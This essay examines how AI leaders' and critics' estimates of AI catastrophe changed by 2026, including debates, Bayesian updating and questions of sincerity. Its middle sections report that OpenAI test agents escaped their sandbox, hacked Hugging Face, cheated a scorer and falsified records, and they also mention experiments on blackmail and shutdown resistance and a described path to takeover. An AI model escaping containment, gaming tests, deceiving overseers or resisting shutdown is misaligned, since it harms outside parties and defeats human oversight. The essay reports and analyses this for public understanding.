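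LeCun's attacks have become more personal since 2023. He told Fortune that Amodei was "completely deluded" and later called him "crazy". He also called effective altruism, the movement that has funded much of AI safety research, "super toxic", and said that its followers inside AI labs suffered from paranoia. He spent much of the interview arguing that warnings do harm because they terrify the public and are "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

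On 22 November LeCun wrote on X that Amodei had exaggerated the dangers since GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, so that open models would become illegal "and he would stay in control". *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) reports that LeCun compared this to the Ottoman Empire's ban on printing in Arabic, and that Anthropic denies ever seeking a ban on open models. In the replies, LeCun called the people around Amodei a messianic cult that wants to save humanity from itself.

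The video that prompted the post was more than three years old. 观察者网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026) relays a technology blog's finding that it came from a Senate hearing on 25 July 2023. In it, Amodei said that a company can monitor a model it controls and cut off users, but can do neither once it has released the model openly. That is true, whatever his motives were, but he and LeCun disagree about whether any model is dangerous enough for this loss of control to matter.

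The history of GPT-2 gives LeCun some support. OpenAI, where Amodei then led research, at first released only a smaller version because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce deceptive text. When Cornell researchers later tested how credible people found the output, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and a version about half its size scored 6.72, so holding back the full one probably prevented little harm. But one excessive warning about fake news in 2019 is poor evidence about the dangers of far more capable agents seven years later.

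LeCun's two accusations are also hard to reconcile, because Amodei can't be deluded about a danger he invented to keep control. A person can sincerely hold a belief that also serves their interests, but showing that the belief serves their interests does little to show that it is wrong.

LeCun's emphasis has changed, but the change is easy to exaggerate because insults make better headlines than arguments about prediction errors. Eleven days after the Fortune interview, he was in Seoul making much the same technical case as in 2023. He now claims more strongly that warning people about AI is itself harmful, and he directs most of his hostility at Amodei.

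### Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander

Other prominent sceptics have different reasons. Jensen Huang, who dismissed Hinton's estimate as unscientific, told an interviewer there was a "0% chance" of an AI doomsday, according to Hong's *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (2026). Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term" in Cerf's *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (2026). He thinks such talk does harm once it dominates public debate.

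The psychologist Steven Pinker has made the fullest case of this kind. He doubted AI catastrophe in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, and Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him describing discussions of the threat as "unmoored from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology, real AI" and much else. In a 2022 exchange discussed in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, he made an argument that LeCun also makes, mocking the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". Commenters gave essentially Russell's reply.

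On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Astral Codex Ten, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling such debates a spectator sport. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", and argued that people who fear AI treat intelligence as a quantity of power that can grow without limit. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

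Unlike LeCun's argument, this one would apply whichever method developers use, to a world model as much as to a chatbot.

Alexander answered on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). His argument assumed only that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, and that later models will be more intelligent still. He pointed out that in 2019, 2022 and 2023 Pinker had doubted AI would get much better. In 2022, for example, the two had argued over whether larger models would overcome failures such as GPT-3's inability to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 did this easily. Alexander also cited evidence that abilities tend to rise together across animal species and across generations of AI, even in skills that developers did not specifically train.

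This is a strong reply to the claim that intelligence is too varied to compare, but it does not address the need for experiments. An AI cannot work out how an untested drug affects the liver just by thinking, and laboratory work takes time, so it would probably need longer to master biology than its intelligence alone suggests. Pinker's limit is much weaker in the two fields that LeCun exempted in Seoul: mathematics, which needs no laboratory, and software, where an AI can run thousands of experiments an hour.

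Pinker replied at length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). He ridiculed "AI 2027", a scenario Alexander co-wrote in which a superintelligence kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030, and attacked Alexander's estimates of the odds of extinction, which have ranged from one in five to one in three. Robbins (2026), in the satirical *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker's description of such estimates as "moods with decimal points". The width of Alexander's range does seem to support that description, but Pinker has no better measurement to justify his confidence that the scenarios are preposterous.

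Robbins also noticed that the two men mostly agree about what to do. Both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it.

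## Which evidence moved whom

Pinker and Alexander watched the same chatbots improve and drew opposite conclusions. The eight figures also saw the same product launches, experiments and accidents, yet some became far more alarmed and others hardly changed their views. One reason is that some evidence bears more on how soon AI will surpass people, and some more on how likely it is to cause a catastrophe once it does. If an AI proves a hard theorem years earlier than expected, people have reason to shorten their timelines, but they learn little about whether such systems are safe. They learn more about safety than about timelines when an AI lies to the people running it.

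| | Early capabilities (ChatGPT, GPT-4) | Experiments on deception and shutdown | Incidents outside the laboratory | Mathematics and AI research in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | GPT-4's common sense | – | Hugging Face breach | Thinks recursive self-improvement is close |
| Bengio | ChatGPT's language, GPT-4's reasoning | Models that resisted shutdown | Hugging Face breach | – |
| Yudkowsky | GPT-4 slightly better than expected | – | Breaches support his existing view | – |
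| Christiano | – | – | Agent that deceived and hacked a software maintainer | Mathematical results, pace of research at Anthropic |
| Altman | – | – | Denies that the breach moved him | Speed of progress, superhuman abilities |
| Amodei | – | Models now misbehave in ways worth studying | Hugging Face breach, milder cases at Anthropic | AI helping to build its successors |
| Musk | – | – | No visible change after the breach | – |
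| LeCun | Sees no world model | – | Blames bad sandboxes | Makes an exception for mathematics and software |

A dash means the person has not prominently cited that kind of evidence as a reason. Musk's row is nearly empty because he has offered only Hinton's opinion as a basis for his percentage.

### Capabilities that came early

ChatGPT and GPT-4 had the greatest effect on Hinton and Bengio, who had thought such systems were decades away. Yudkowsky and Christiano already took rapid progress seriously, so they had less to revise. A few people in AI safety lowered their estimates in 2023 because they were surprised by governments' interest in GPT-4 but not by the model itself.

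Surprise at AI's progress was still common three years later. On 24 October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Superforecasters, for example, had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

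The heads of AI companies were the only group whose forecasts were mostly too optimistic, and then only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that a reader would have done well to take a company head's "in six months" as six to 18 months. Todd had argued for short timelines himself, so the result supports his own view, but he also faulted his own forecasts. In March 2025 he expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September 2026 it had scored 94%.

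These results are a reason to rely less on superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, such as the 0.88% estimate to which the Effective Altruism Forum essayist gave 60% of the weight. If that estimate assumed slow progress, it is probably too low. But Todd scored predictions about what AI can do, and a forecaster who was wrong about that could still be right that AI will be easy to control.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel shortened his timeline because of AI's progress. On the Limitless Podcast in July 2025, he gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. If the chance is the same each year, that is about 6% a year, or roughly 26% by 2030. In mid-2026, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes videos about mathematics, discussed in an interview whether an AI that discovers new proofs counts as AGI and why most real-world tasks are hard to turn into training exercises.

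On 13 November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel wrote that he had changed his mind. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

It is reasonable to expect similar progress in AI research, because a computer can check many of the results in both fields. It can verify a formal proof or measure whether a new training method makes a model better at predicting text. Developers can therefore reward success automatically, which makes training much easier. However, proving a theorem takes little besides computing time for the reasoning itself, while an AI experiment may occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Patel and Sanderson also talked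 about how people can take a long time, sometimes a century, to find out whether a new concept was a breakthrough. AI research may slow if it comes to depend on such concepts.

Christiano cited much the same evidence. LeCun also knew of AI's success in mathematics but didn't become more worried. This difference is expected given their views of the danger, because a shorter timeline adds a lot to an estimate like Christiano's but barely changes one as low as LeCun's.

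### Experiments in which models misbehaved

Evidence about behaviour could narrow that gap, because it is relevant to how dangerous a very capable AI would be. Bengio relies most on experiments in which models deceived people or resisted shutdown. Yudkowsky had already predicted such behaviour, so he had little reason to change his estimate. LeCun can reply that the experiments tested language models, which he expects a different design to replace.

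Researchers learned from the blackmail experiments that a model is capable of blackmail, but not how often it would get into such a situation by itself, because they had set up the temptation.

By October 2026, Hinton was citing examples that nobody had staged. In an interview that month, he said he had already seen AI systems go past the limits people set and look for another route, according to 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026). The Chinese site described this as a theoretical problem becoming an engineering one.

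### The Hugging Face breach

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test case, since nobody intended it and most of the eight have commented on it. From May onwards, OpenAI was training and testing several new models, including one it never meant to release. It wanted most of the agents to work separately and offline, but they found ways to contact one another and reach the internet. The worst of this behavior happened during ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to find a hidden answer.

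Some of the tasks may be impossible. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that they found 1,200 agents exchanging 70,000 messages, and that 700 of those agents joined the attack. The agents had already discovered how to produce the answers without solving the tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could hide their cheating from it. The effort was wasted, because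 OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how an agent had reached its answer.

The agents took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face and later gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible, and it said so on 21 July. Altman called it "a significant security incident" in a statement quoted in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). One of his teams had seen unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company failed to act on several such signs.

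Hinton told the Guardian that science fiction used to be full of AIs that got out of control, learned to communicate with one another and reacted with strong emotion. In remarks relayed by 字母榜, he said that people considered this pure fantasy a few years ago and that all of it had now happened. According to Egan's *Godfather of AI* (2026), Hinton had already told CNN in August that people should expect more rogue AIs.

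LeCun told Fortune that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that such incidents were "totally preventable". Constantin said he thinks many AI labs lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

Hinton and LeCun agree more than they seem to. Both think that today's systems mainly pursue the goals people give them, and this worries Hinton. They disagree about whether engineers can keep such a system within safe limits as it becomes more capable.

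Taken literally, LeCun's first claim is wrong. OpenAI asked the agents to break into test software, but they broke into another company. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway, while others refused to take part. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to help the group, which nobody had asked them to do. The agents were pursuing something like the passing score that training had rewarded, and this led them well outside their instructions.

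LeCun has a better case that OpenAI could have prevented the breach. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses for customers. It later found in a similar test that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI also has a system that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not switched it on for the original test. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

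A 100-fold reduction might still not be enough with so many agents. It would have cut the number that joined the attack from 700 to seven, but the collaboration had started when other agents found a single request for help. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

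The problem extends beyond one company's sandbox. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. This count doesn't show whether such behaviour is common or extremely rare, because we don't know how many times people ran those agents.

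Further facts could help decide between the two readings:

| What people still need to learn | Would favour LeCun | Would favour Hinton |
|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI's prompt said | It told agents to get the answer by any means | It told them to stay within the test |
| How the same agents behave with clear limits and no easy way out | They stop or report that the task is impossible | They keep looking for a way out |
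| Whom the agents were trying to fool | Only the automatic scorer | Their human supervisors as well |
| What happens as models and security both improve | Incidents become rarer and milder | Incidents become more serious |

OpenAI could settle the first point by publishing the prompt, which Forlini noticed was missing from its report. The last would be the most informative. LeCun could blame any single breach on careless engineers, but carelessness would be a weak explanation for a rising series of breaches if security had clearly improved.

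*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) already partly answers the third point. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes that the agents were trying to deceive the scorer, but that people rely on the same records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. She can't rule out that agents found better ways to alter the records after 13 July, the last day she and her colleagues examined.

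Cotra had expected to find a few agents escaping separately to look for answers to steal, but found a large group cooperating on ways to cheat and hide it. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". When readers asked what she meant, she explained that within six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that they could then recruit newer models and gradually gain control of the company's research.

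The phrase is best read as a report of how alarmed she was, since nobody can measure half of a takeover. Her surprise is still useful evidence. She knew the field well and listed what she had got wrong, so her change of mind is easier to assess than a new percentage would be.

### How far one event should move an estimate

How much the breach should change someone's estimate depends on how likely it was in a world heading for catastrophe, compared with a world that isn't. The calculation is easiest with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

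new odds = old odds × (chance of the event if catastrophe is coming ÷ chance of the event if it isn't)

Suppose the breach was twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Someone with a 10% estimate starts with odds of 1 to 9. The breach doubles those odds to 2 to 9, which is a probability of 2/11, or about 18%.

| Estimate before | Estimate after | Change in percentage points |
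|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 18% | 8 |
| 95% | 97% | 2 |

If three people with low, middling and high estimates all double their odds of an AI catastrophe after the same event, only the one in the middle will seem to have changed their mind. Yudkowsky once gave 99.5%, and doubling his odds would take him to about 99.75%. Someone at 0.01%, where lists of estimates tend to put LeCun, would go to 0.02%, and would need about ten such events, each independent of the others, to get near 10%.

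Independence matters because people can easily count the same evidence repeatedly. Doubling the odds ten times would raise a 10% estimate to 99%. METR's 44 incidents can't justify an increase anywhere near that large, since the companies use similar training methods and one fault in those methods could produce many incidents. After the first few, another incident of the same kind should change people's estimates much less.

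Another reason LeCun's estimate has stayed steady is that he expects poorly secured agents to break out of their sandboxes whether or not AI is heading for catastrophe. If he is right, the breach is equally likely in either case, so the likelihood ratio is one and nobody should change their estimate because of it. His critics therefore have to show that the breach would have been less likely if AI were not heading for catastrophe. The agents' attempts to hide their cheating support the critics' case, since a badly built sandbox explains how the agents got out but not why they tried to alter the records.

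The ratio could even be below one, because an early accident that does little damage gives companies a reason to fix their methods and may leave the world safer than if there had been no warning. By late August OpenAI had tightened its security and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Cotra is less hopeful, because a future swarm may be better at hiding what it does and companies may conceal what they find.

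### Evidence that people could see coming

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a pattern he had noticed in others and in himself. A company releases a better model, and people who were not worried become much more worried. This makes sense if the model surprised them, but if they had expected AI to improve that much, they should already have been more worried.

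Take the person with the 10% estimate again, before they know whether the breach will happen. Suppose that it has an 80% chance of happening if catastrophe is coming and a 40% chance if it isn't:

chance of the breach = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.44

estimate if it happens = 0.08 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 18%

estimate if it doesn't = 0.02 ÷ 0.56 ≈ 3.6%

average = 0.44 × 18.2% + 0.56 × 3.6% ≈ 10%

The possible rises and falls in a person's estimate, weighted by how likely each is, should cancel out. Someone who expects future evidence to raise their estimate on average should therefore raise it now.

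Carlsmith notes that the direction of a change can be predictable. A person who is 99% sure who won an election expects the newspaper to make them surer. This is consistent with the rule because there is also a 1% chance that the newspaper will take them down to zero. But under the rule, nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their estimate will ever double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold.

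He had made this mistake himself. In 2021 he published a 5% estimate of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would build sufficiently advanced AI by then, which together imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives. But when he imagined facing machines that outdid humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to feel much more afraid than an 8% risk would warrant. He soon more than doubled his estimate. He compares the error to that of young men who know that war is terrible but do not feel it until they reach the trenches.

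Some people can correctly expect to become more worried. Carlsmith's example, suggested to him by the researcher Katja Grace, is a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk is 8%. Halfway there, they will see a sign if there is no waterfall. Most likely there will be no sign, and their estimate will rise to 10%. Similarly, someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably safe will grow more worried as it approaches. But the increase should be small, and a passenger who jumps from 8% to 50% when no sign appears did not really believe the 8%.

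Carlsmith's argument counts against Altman's change of view more than any other since 2022. In 2024 Altman forecast superintelligence within "a few thousand days", yet in September 2026 he attributed his alarm to the speed of progress and the models' superhuman abilities. He had predicted those abilities, and if he is typical of the company heads in Todd's review, progress was no faster than he expected. The breach would be a better explanation for his alarm, but he denied that he was reacting to it. Either the breach affected him more than he admitted, or he hadn't fully absorbed his own forecast.

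Hinton and Bengio have a better defence, because the timing surprised them. But both had expected machines to surpass people eventually, and in 2023 they also became much more worried about what such machines would do. ChatGPT and GPT-4 provided little evidence about that. Bengio now admits that he avoided taking Russell's argument seriously, so he largely accepts the criticism. Hinton can answer that he had thought of something new, the advantage of digital copies. Carlsmith's rule covers evidence people could have expected, but he advises people who discover a flaw in their reasoning to say "oops" and not to protect their old number for the sake of consistency.

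The argument counts less against Christiano. He raised his one-year estimate from 4% to about 10%, and by Carlsmith's rule he could have assigned up to a 40% chance in advance to a rise that large. Anyone who thinks superintelligence is dangerous should also expect their one-year estimate to rise as superintelligence gets closer, even if their estimate of the total risk stays the same. But he said in Toronto that recent events were what he would expect shortly before a disaster. If he had long expected such warnings at some point, his 2023 estimates should have allowed for them, and only their early arrival was new information.

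Amodei changed his policy but not clearly his estimate, so the rule has little bearing on him.

Anyone who is nearly certain of either outcome must also be confident that their estimate will stay close to where it is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% must be at least 99% sure that no evidence will ever bring them to 1%. LeCun should hesitate to be that sure, given his failed prediction about "GPT-5000" and the pushed table. Likewise, someone who gives humanity a 0.5% chance of survival can allow at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 5%.

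Carlsmith recalls a worried colleague saying in 2018 that he would accept observations as grounds for concern, but only abstract arguments as grounds for comfort. This violates the rule, under which anyone who raised their estimate from 10% to 18% because of the Hugging Face breach should, on the same assumptions, have lowered it to 3.6% if the breach hadn't happened. If agents become much more capable in 2027 and careful monitoring finds nothing similar, people who cite the breach as a warning should become less worried.

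## Whether the statements are sincere

Carlsmith's rule applies to the estimates people really hold, and many critics doubt that the heads of AI companies state theirs honestly. This suspicion reached a wide audience in September 2026, when two Anthropic researchers spoke publicly about human extinction a few weeks before the company sold shares to the public.

### What each side accuses the other of

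Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, separates three accusations that critics often run together. One is that the warnings are advertising, because an AI powerful enough to kill everyone must also be able to do a company's routine work. This is unconvincing as a pitch to customers, who have little use for software that its maker can't control. Many would rather use smaller, cheaper models anyway, according to Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*. Investors are a more plausible audience because they pay for what a company might build later, and a company that fears its next model sounds close to building something very valuable.

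Others say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as plagiarism and water use. But Amodei has also warned about near-term harms, which he would be unlikely to do if he wanted the public to ignore the near future. In 2025 he said that AI could soon eliminate half of entry-level jobs and raise unemployment to 20%, a prediction that *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026) lists among his exaggerations.

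The most common accusation is regulatory capture, which LeCun was already alleging in 2023. Safety rules tend to cost large companies a much smaller share of their revenue. If testing cost $20 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of it, while a start-up with $50 million would spend 40%. In May 2023 Altman agreed with senators who suggested an agency to license large AI models. According to *SB-1047, ChatGPT and AI's Game of Thrones*, he had already met members of the committee in private, with no AI safety policy organisations invited, and outsiders saw the hearing as an attempt at capture. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* noted that a truly sophisticated strategy probably wouldn't involve making an enemy of the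 federal government.

Whether a rule protects the company that asks for it depends on what the rule limits. A licence for every large model would burden newcomers most. The legally required waiting period that Amodei wants would slow whichever company had just advanced the frontier, often Anthropic, and give the others time to catch up. But a cap on how fast any company may improve would protect the leader, because its rivals could not overtake it. Amodei has also asked for limits on the rate of progress, so until legislators write the details, it is reasonable to suspect that his proposals serve Anthropic. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence is already making AI more consolidated and less transparent, which could be true even if everyone who expresses that fear is sincere.

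People who dismiss the danger also have money at stake. Huang sells AI chips, and LeCun runs AMI Labs, which Alexander values at $3 billion. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups have promoted attacks on people who warn about AI, though he concedes that well-funded groups promote the warnings too.

The heads of the largest technology companies have mostly played down the danger. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and in 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about AGI showing up. Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* describes a 2014 meeting at which Zuckerberg, backed by LeCun and other researchers, tried to get Musk to tone down his warnings because he did not want legislators to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.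 If warnings were generally good for business, more of these executives would presumably give them.

### Coxon, Hubinger and the share sale

Jacob Coxon spent three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives."

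Coxon wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ..." and that this was not a marketing stunt. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not make such a decision alone.

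Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at over 10% within the next decade, a longer timeframe than Coxon's deadline, which was about four years away. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but admitted that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

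Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for either a terrible communications blunder or calculated fear marketing, because Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. A marketing department might have approved the 10% estimate, but probably not the admission that Anthropic had no plan, which gives legislators a reason to stop the company. Hubinger more likely said what he thought. Hinton, Musk and Amodei had already given odds at least as high.

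Sharp rejected both explanations. He accepted that the people giving the warnings might be "well-intentioned and sincere", but called the warnings ridiculous and irresponsible. He thought the public should treat AI researchers as fringe activists who are sometimes right and often wrong. He pointed out that launching a nuclear weapon almost always requires several people, and that banks keep backups disconnected from the internet. These are useful objections to particular disaster stories, but their strength doesn't depend on whether the warnings are sincere.

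Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September and said on television the next day that he agreed with Coxon. According to Olson, he also mentioned Coxon's view that Anthropic was the safest company to build the technology, which was convenient before a share sale.

Anthropic's prospectus, which followed in October, warns investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and also lists Amodei's reputation as a risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors, against 15,600 for Meta and 50,400 for Quantinuum, another technology company. These warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Investors can sue over a serious risk that a company leaves out, and listing one has almost no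 downside, so any careful lawyer would have included extinction after Hubinger's post.

### Alexander's rebuttal

On 15 October, Alexander called all three accusations "clearly false". He argued that experts outside the big companies are just as worried, that company heads gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such plots would be "incredibly dumb".

Alexander's evidence about experts is a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to be given higher priority. So people can worry about AI without owning part of an AI company. But to show that outsiders are just as worried as company staff, Alexander would need comparable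 answers from the staff, and he gives none. Hubinger's 10% was for extinction alone, within ten years, so he may be much more worried than a typical respondent. Some independent experts, such as Michael I. Jordan and Melanie Mitchell, are also unconvinced of the danger.

Alexander makes some mistakes about individual experts. He writes that Bengio said in 2023 that he "regretted his life's work", but links to Bengio's speech to the UN Security Council three years later. The phrase probably comes from a headline. *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets* (Pringle, 2023) used similar words and included the "lost" remark that Bengio denies making. Four weeks earlier, *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023), in the same magazine, had reported that Hinton regretted his life's work. Alexander could have made the same point by quoting Bengio's own essay from that summer,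 in which Bengio wrote that he had been "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore how people might misuse his research.

He also writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, although Hinton worked for Google until 2023. He counts Christiano among the people who left AI companies and then raised the alarm, without mentioning that Christiano had joined OpenAI's board five weeks before. These slips weaken his list, but his conclusion still holds because Bengio's case alone shows that a leading expert can become alarmed without having an AI company to promote.

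Alexander's evidence about company heads is stronger, because they could not have been exaggerating the danger to sell products that did not exist yet. Amodei discussed the risk from superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in a 62-page debate dated 27 October 2013. OpenAI did not exist then, and according to Alexander, Amodei did not work in technology. Altman first warned of the danger publicly ten months before he co-founded OpenAI. LeCun's sincerity is harder to test this way, because his best-known dismissals of the danger date from after he joined Facebook in 2013. But he has kept the same view since leaving, and while he was there he criticised language models that the company was spending heavily on.

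An early warning is good evidence that a person believed in the danger, but it doesn't show that everything they have said since is sincere. In a 2017 podcast, when Amodei was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said he feared a race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could be made to cooperate. His 2026 request for cooperation therefore matches a view he expressed before he ran a company, but his request for a slowdown is newer, since in 2023 he thought the idea made little sense.

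Alexander's claim that a plot would be dumb is the weakest of the three. Companies sometimes carry out foolish plans, and this one might have worked. Anthropic's share sale in November succeeded, so the warnings evidently did not frighten investors away. They may not have attracted investors either, because a company growing as fast as Anthropic would have found buyers anyway. Alexander's claim is more persuasive if the goal was regulatory capture. A company that persuades legislators its product could kill everyone may hope for rules that only it can afford to follow, but get a ban instead, such as the one Senator Sanders had already proposed.

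### Constant belief, changing emphasis

None of this rules out the more careful accusation that someone has believed the same thing for years but talks about it only when that is useful. Critics say this of Altman. They think he used fear of AI to attract money and staff, then played down the danger once safety rules threatened to burden OpenAI.

The timing of Altman's statements partly fits the suspicion that they follow OpenAI's interests. In 2022, OpenAI lobbied the European Union to weaken its planned AI law, arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system. In May 2023, Altman supported licensing in Washington and signed the statement on extinction. That November, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." In September 2024, his essay "The Intelligence Age" named upheaval in the labour market as its only specific downside. OpenAI had recently opposed SB 1047, a California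 bill that would have imposed binding safety rules on developers, and the governor vetoed it the same month. When a Fox News interviewer later asked Altman what would happen if an AI tool decided to take over, he replied that tools were in many senses already smarter than people and that society knew how to deal with them.

Altman may also have sincerely concluded that the danger was smaller than he had feared, because ChatGPT mostly did what its users asked. He has never published an estimate that could show whether he changed his mind. Amodei's case is clearer because he has published estimates. In October 2024 he released "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay of about 14,000 words on how well things could go, partly to correct his reputation as a doomer. His stated odds of catastrophe were no lower the year after the essay than the year before, so he had changed his emphasis without becoming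 more optimistic.

In September 2026, while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares, Altman expressed more alarm publicly and postponed the sale. If his emphasis simply followed his interests, he should have stayed quiet. Critics can reply that OpenAI needed to look responsible after the Hugging Face breach, and that may be true. But if they can explain both reassurance and alarm by self-interest, neither is evidence of it. The accusation would be more useful if critics predicted what Altman would do.

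### Costs, private words and actions

Statements that lose the speaker money are harder to explain as strategy. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and his shares would have started to vest at six, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. If he had waited two more months, he could have kept some of them and made the same accusations. He told Mills that he had nothing more to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, which would rise if talk of extinction made all AI companies look more valuable, but he also accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, which seems unlikely to raise its share price.

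Hinton also left his employer, but partly because of his age, so it is harder to know what he gave up. Umoh points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the longer a person has worked on something they later call dangerous, the harder it is to tell principled dissent from a wish for absolution. That applies more to Hinton and Bengio, who have done decades of research, than to Coxon. Altman's postponement delayed OpenAI's access to investors' money, but a company can have several reasons to delay a share sale, and the public has only Altman's account of them.

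Private remarks are useful because the speaker isn't trying to impress the public. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley proposed to executives that AI companies avoid a "catastrophic" arms race by forming a coalition, which would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. His proposal matches what Amodei said on the podcast that year. By Hedley's account, Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. Nine years later, Brockman and Altman jointly proposed limits on AI. That is a large change for Brockman, though Hedley's memory is the only evidence of his earlier view.

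Musk sounded much bleaker when he spoke to his Neuralink staff in 2017 than in the odds he has given in public since 2024. He may have changed his mind, so the gap doesn't prove that he was hiding his real opinion. But we would expect someone who used fear to sell AI to sound more frightened in public than in private, and Musk did the opposite. *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026) quotes him as saying in September 2026 that when people at Anthropic and OpenAI call their models very dangerous, "I think we should believe them". He also mocked their warnings that same week.

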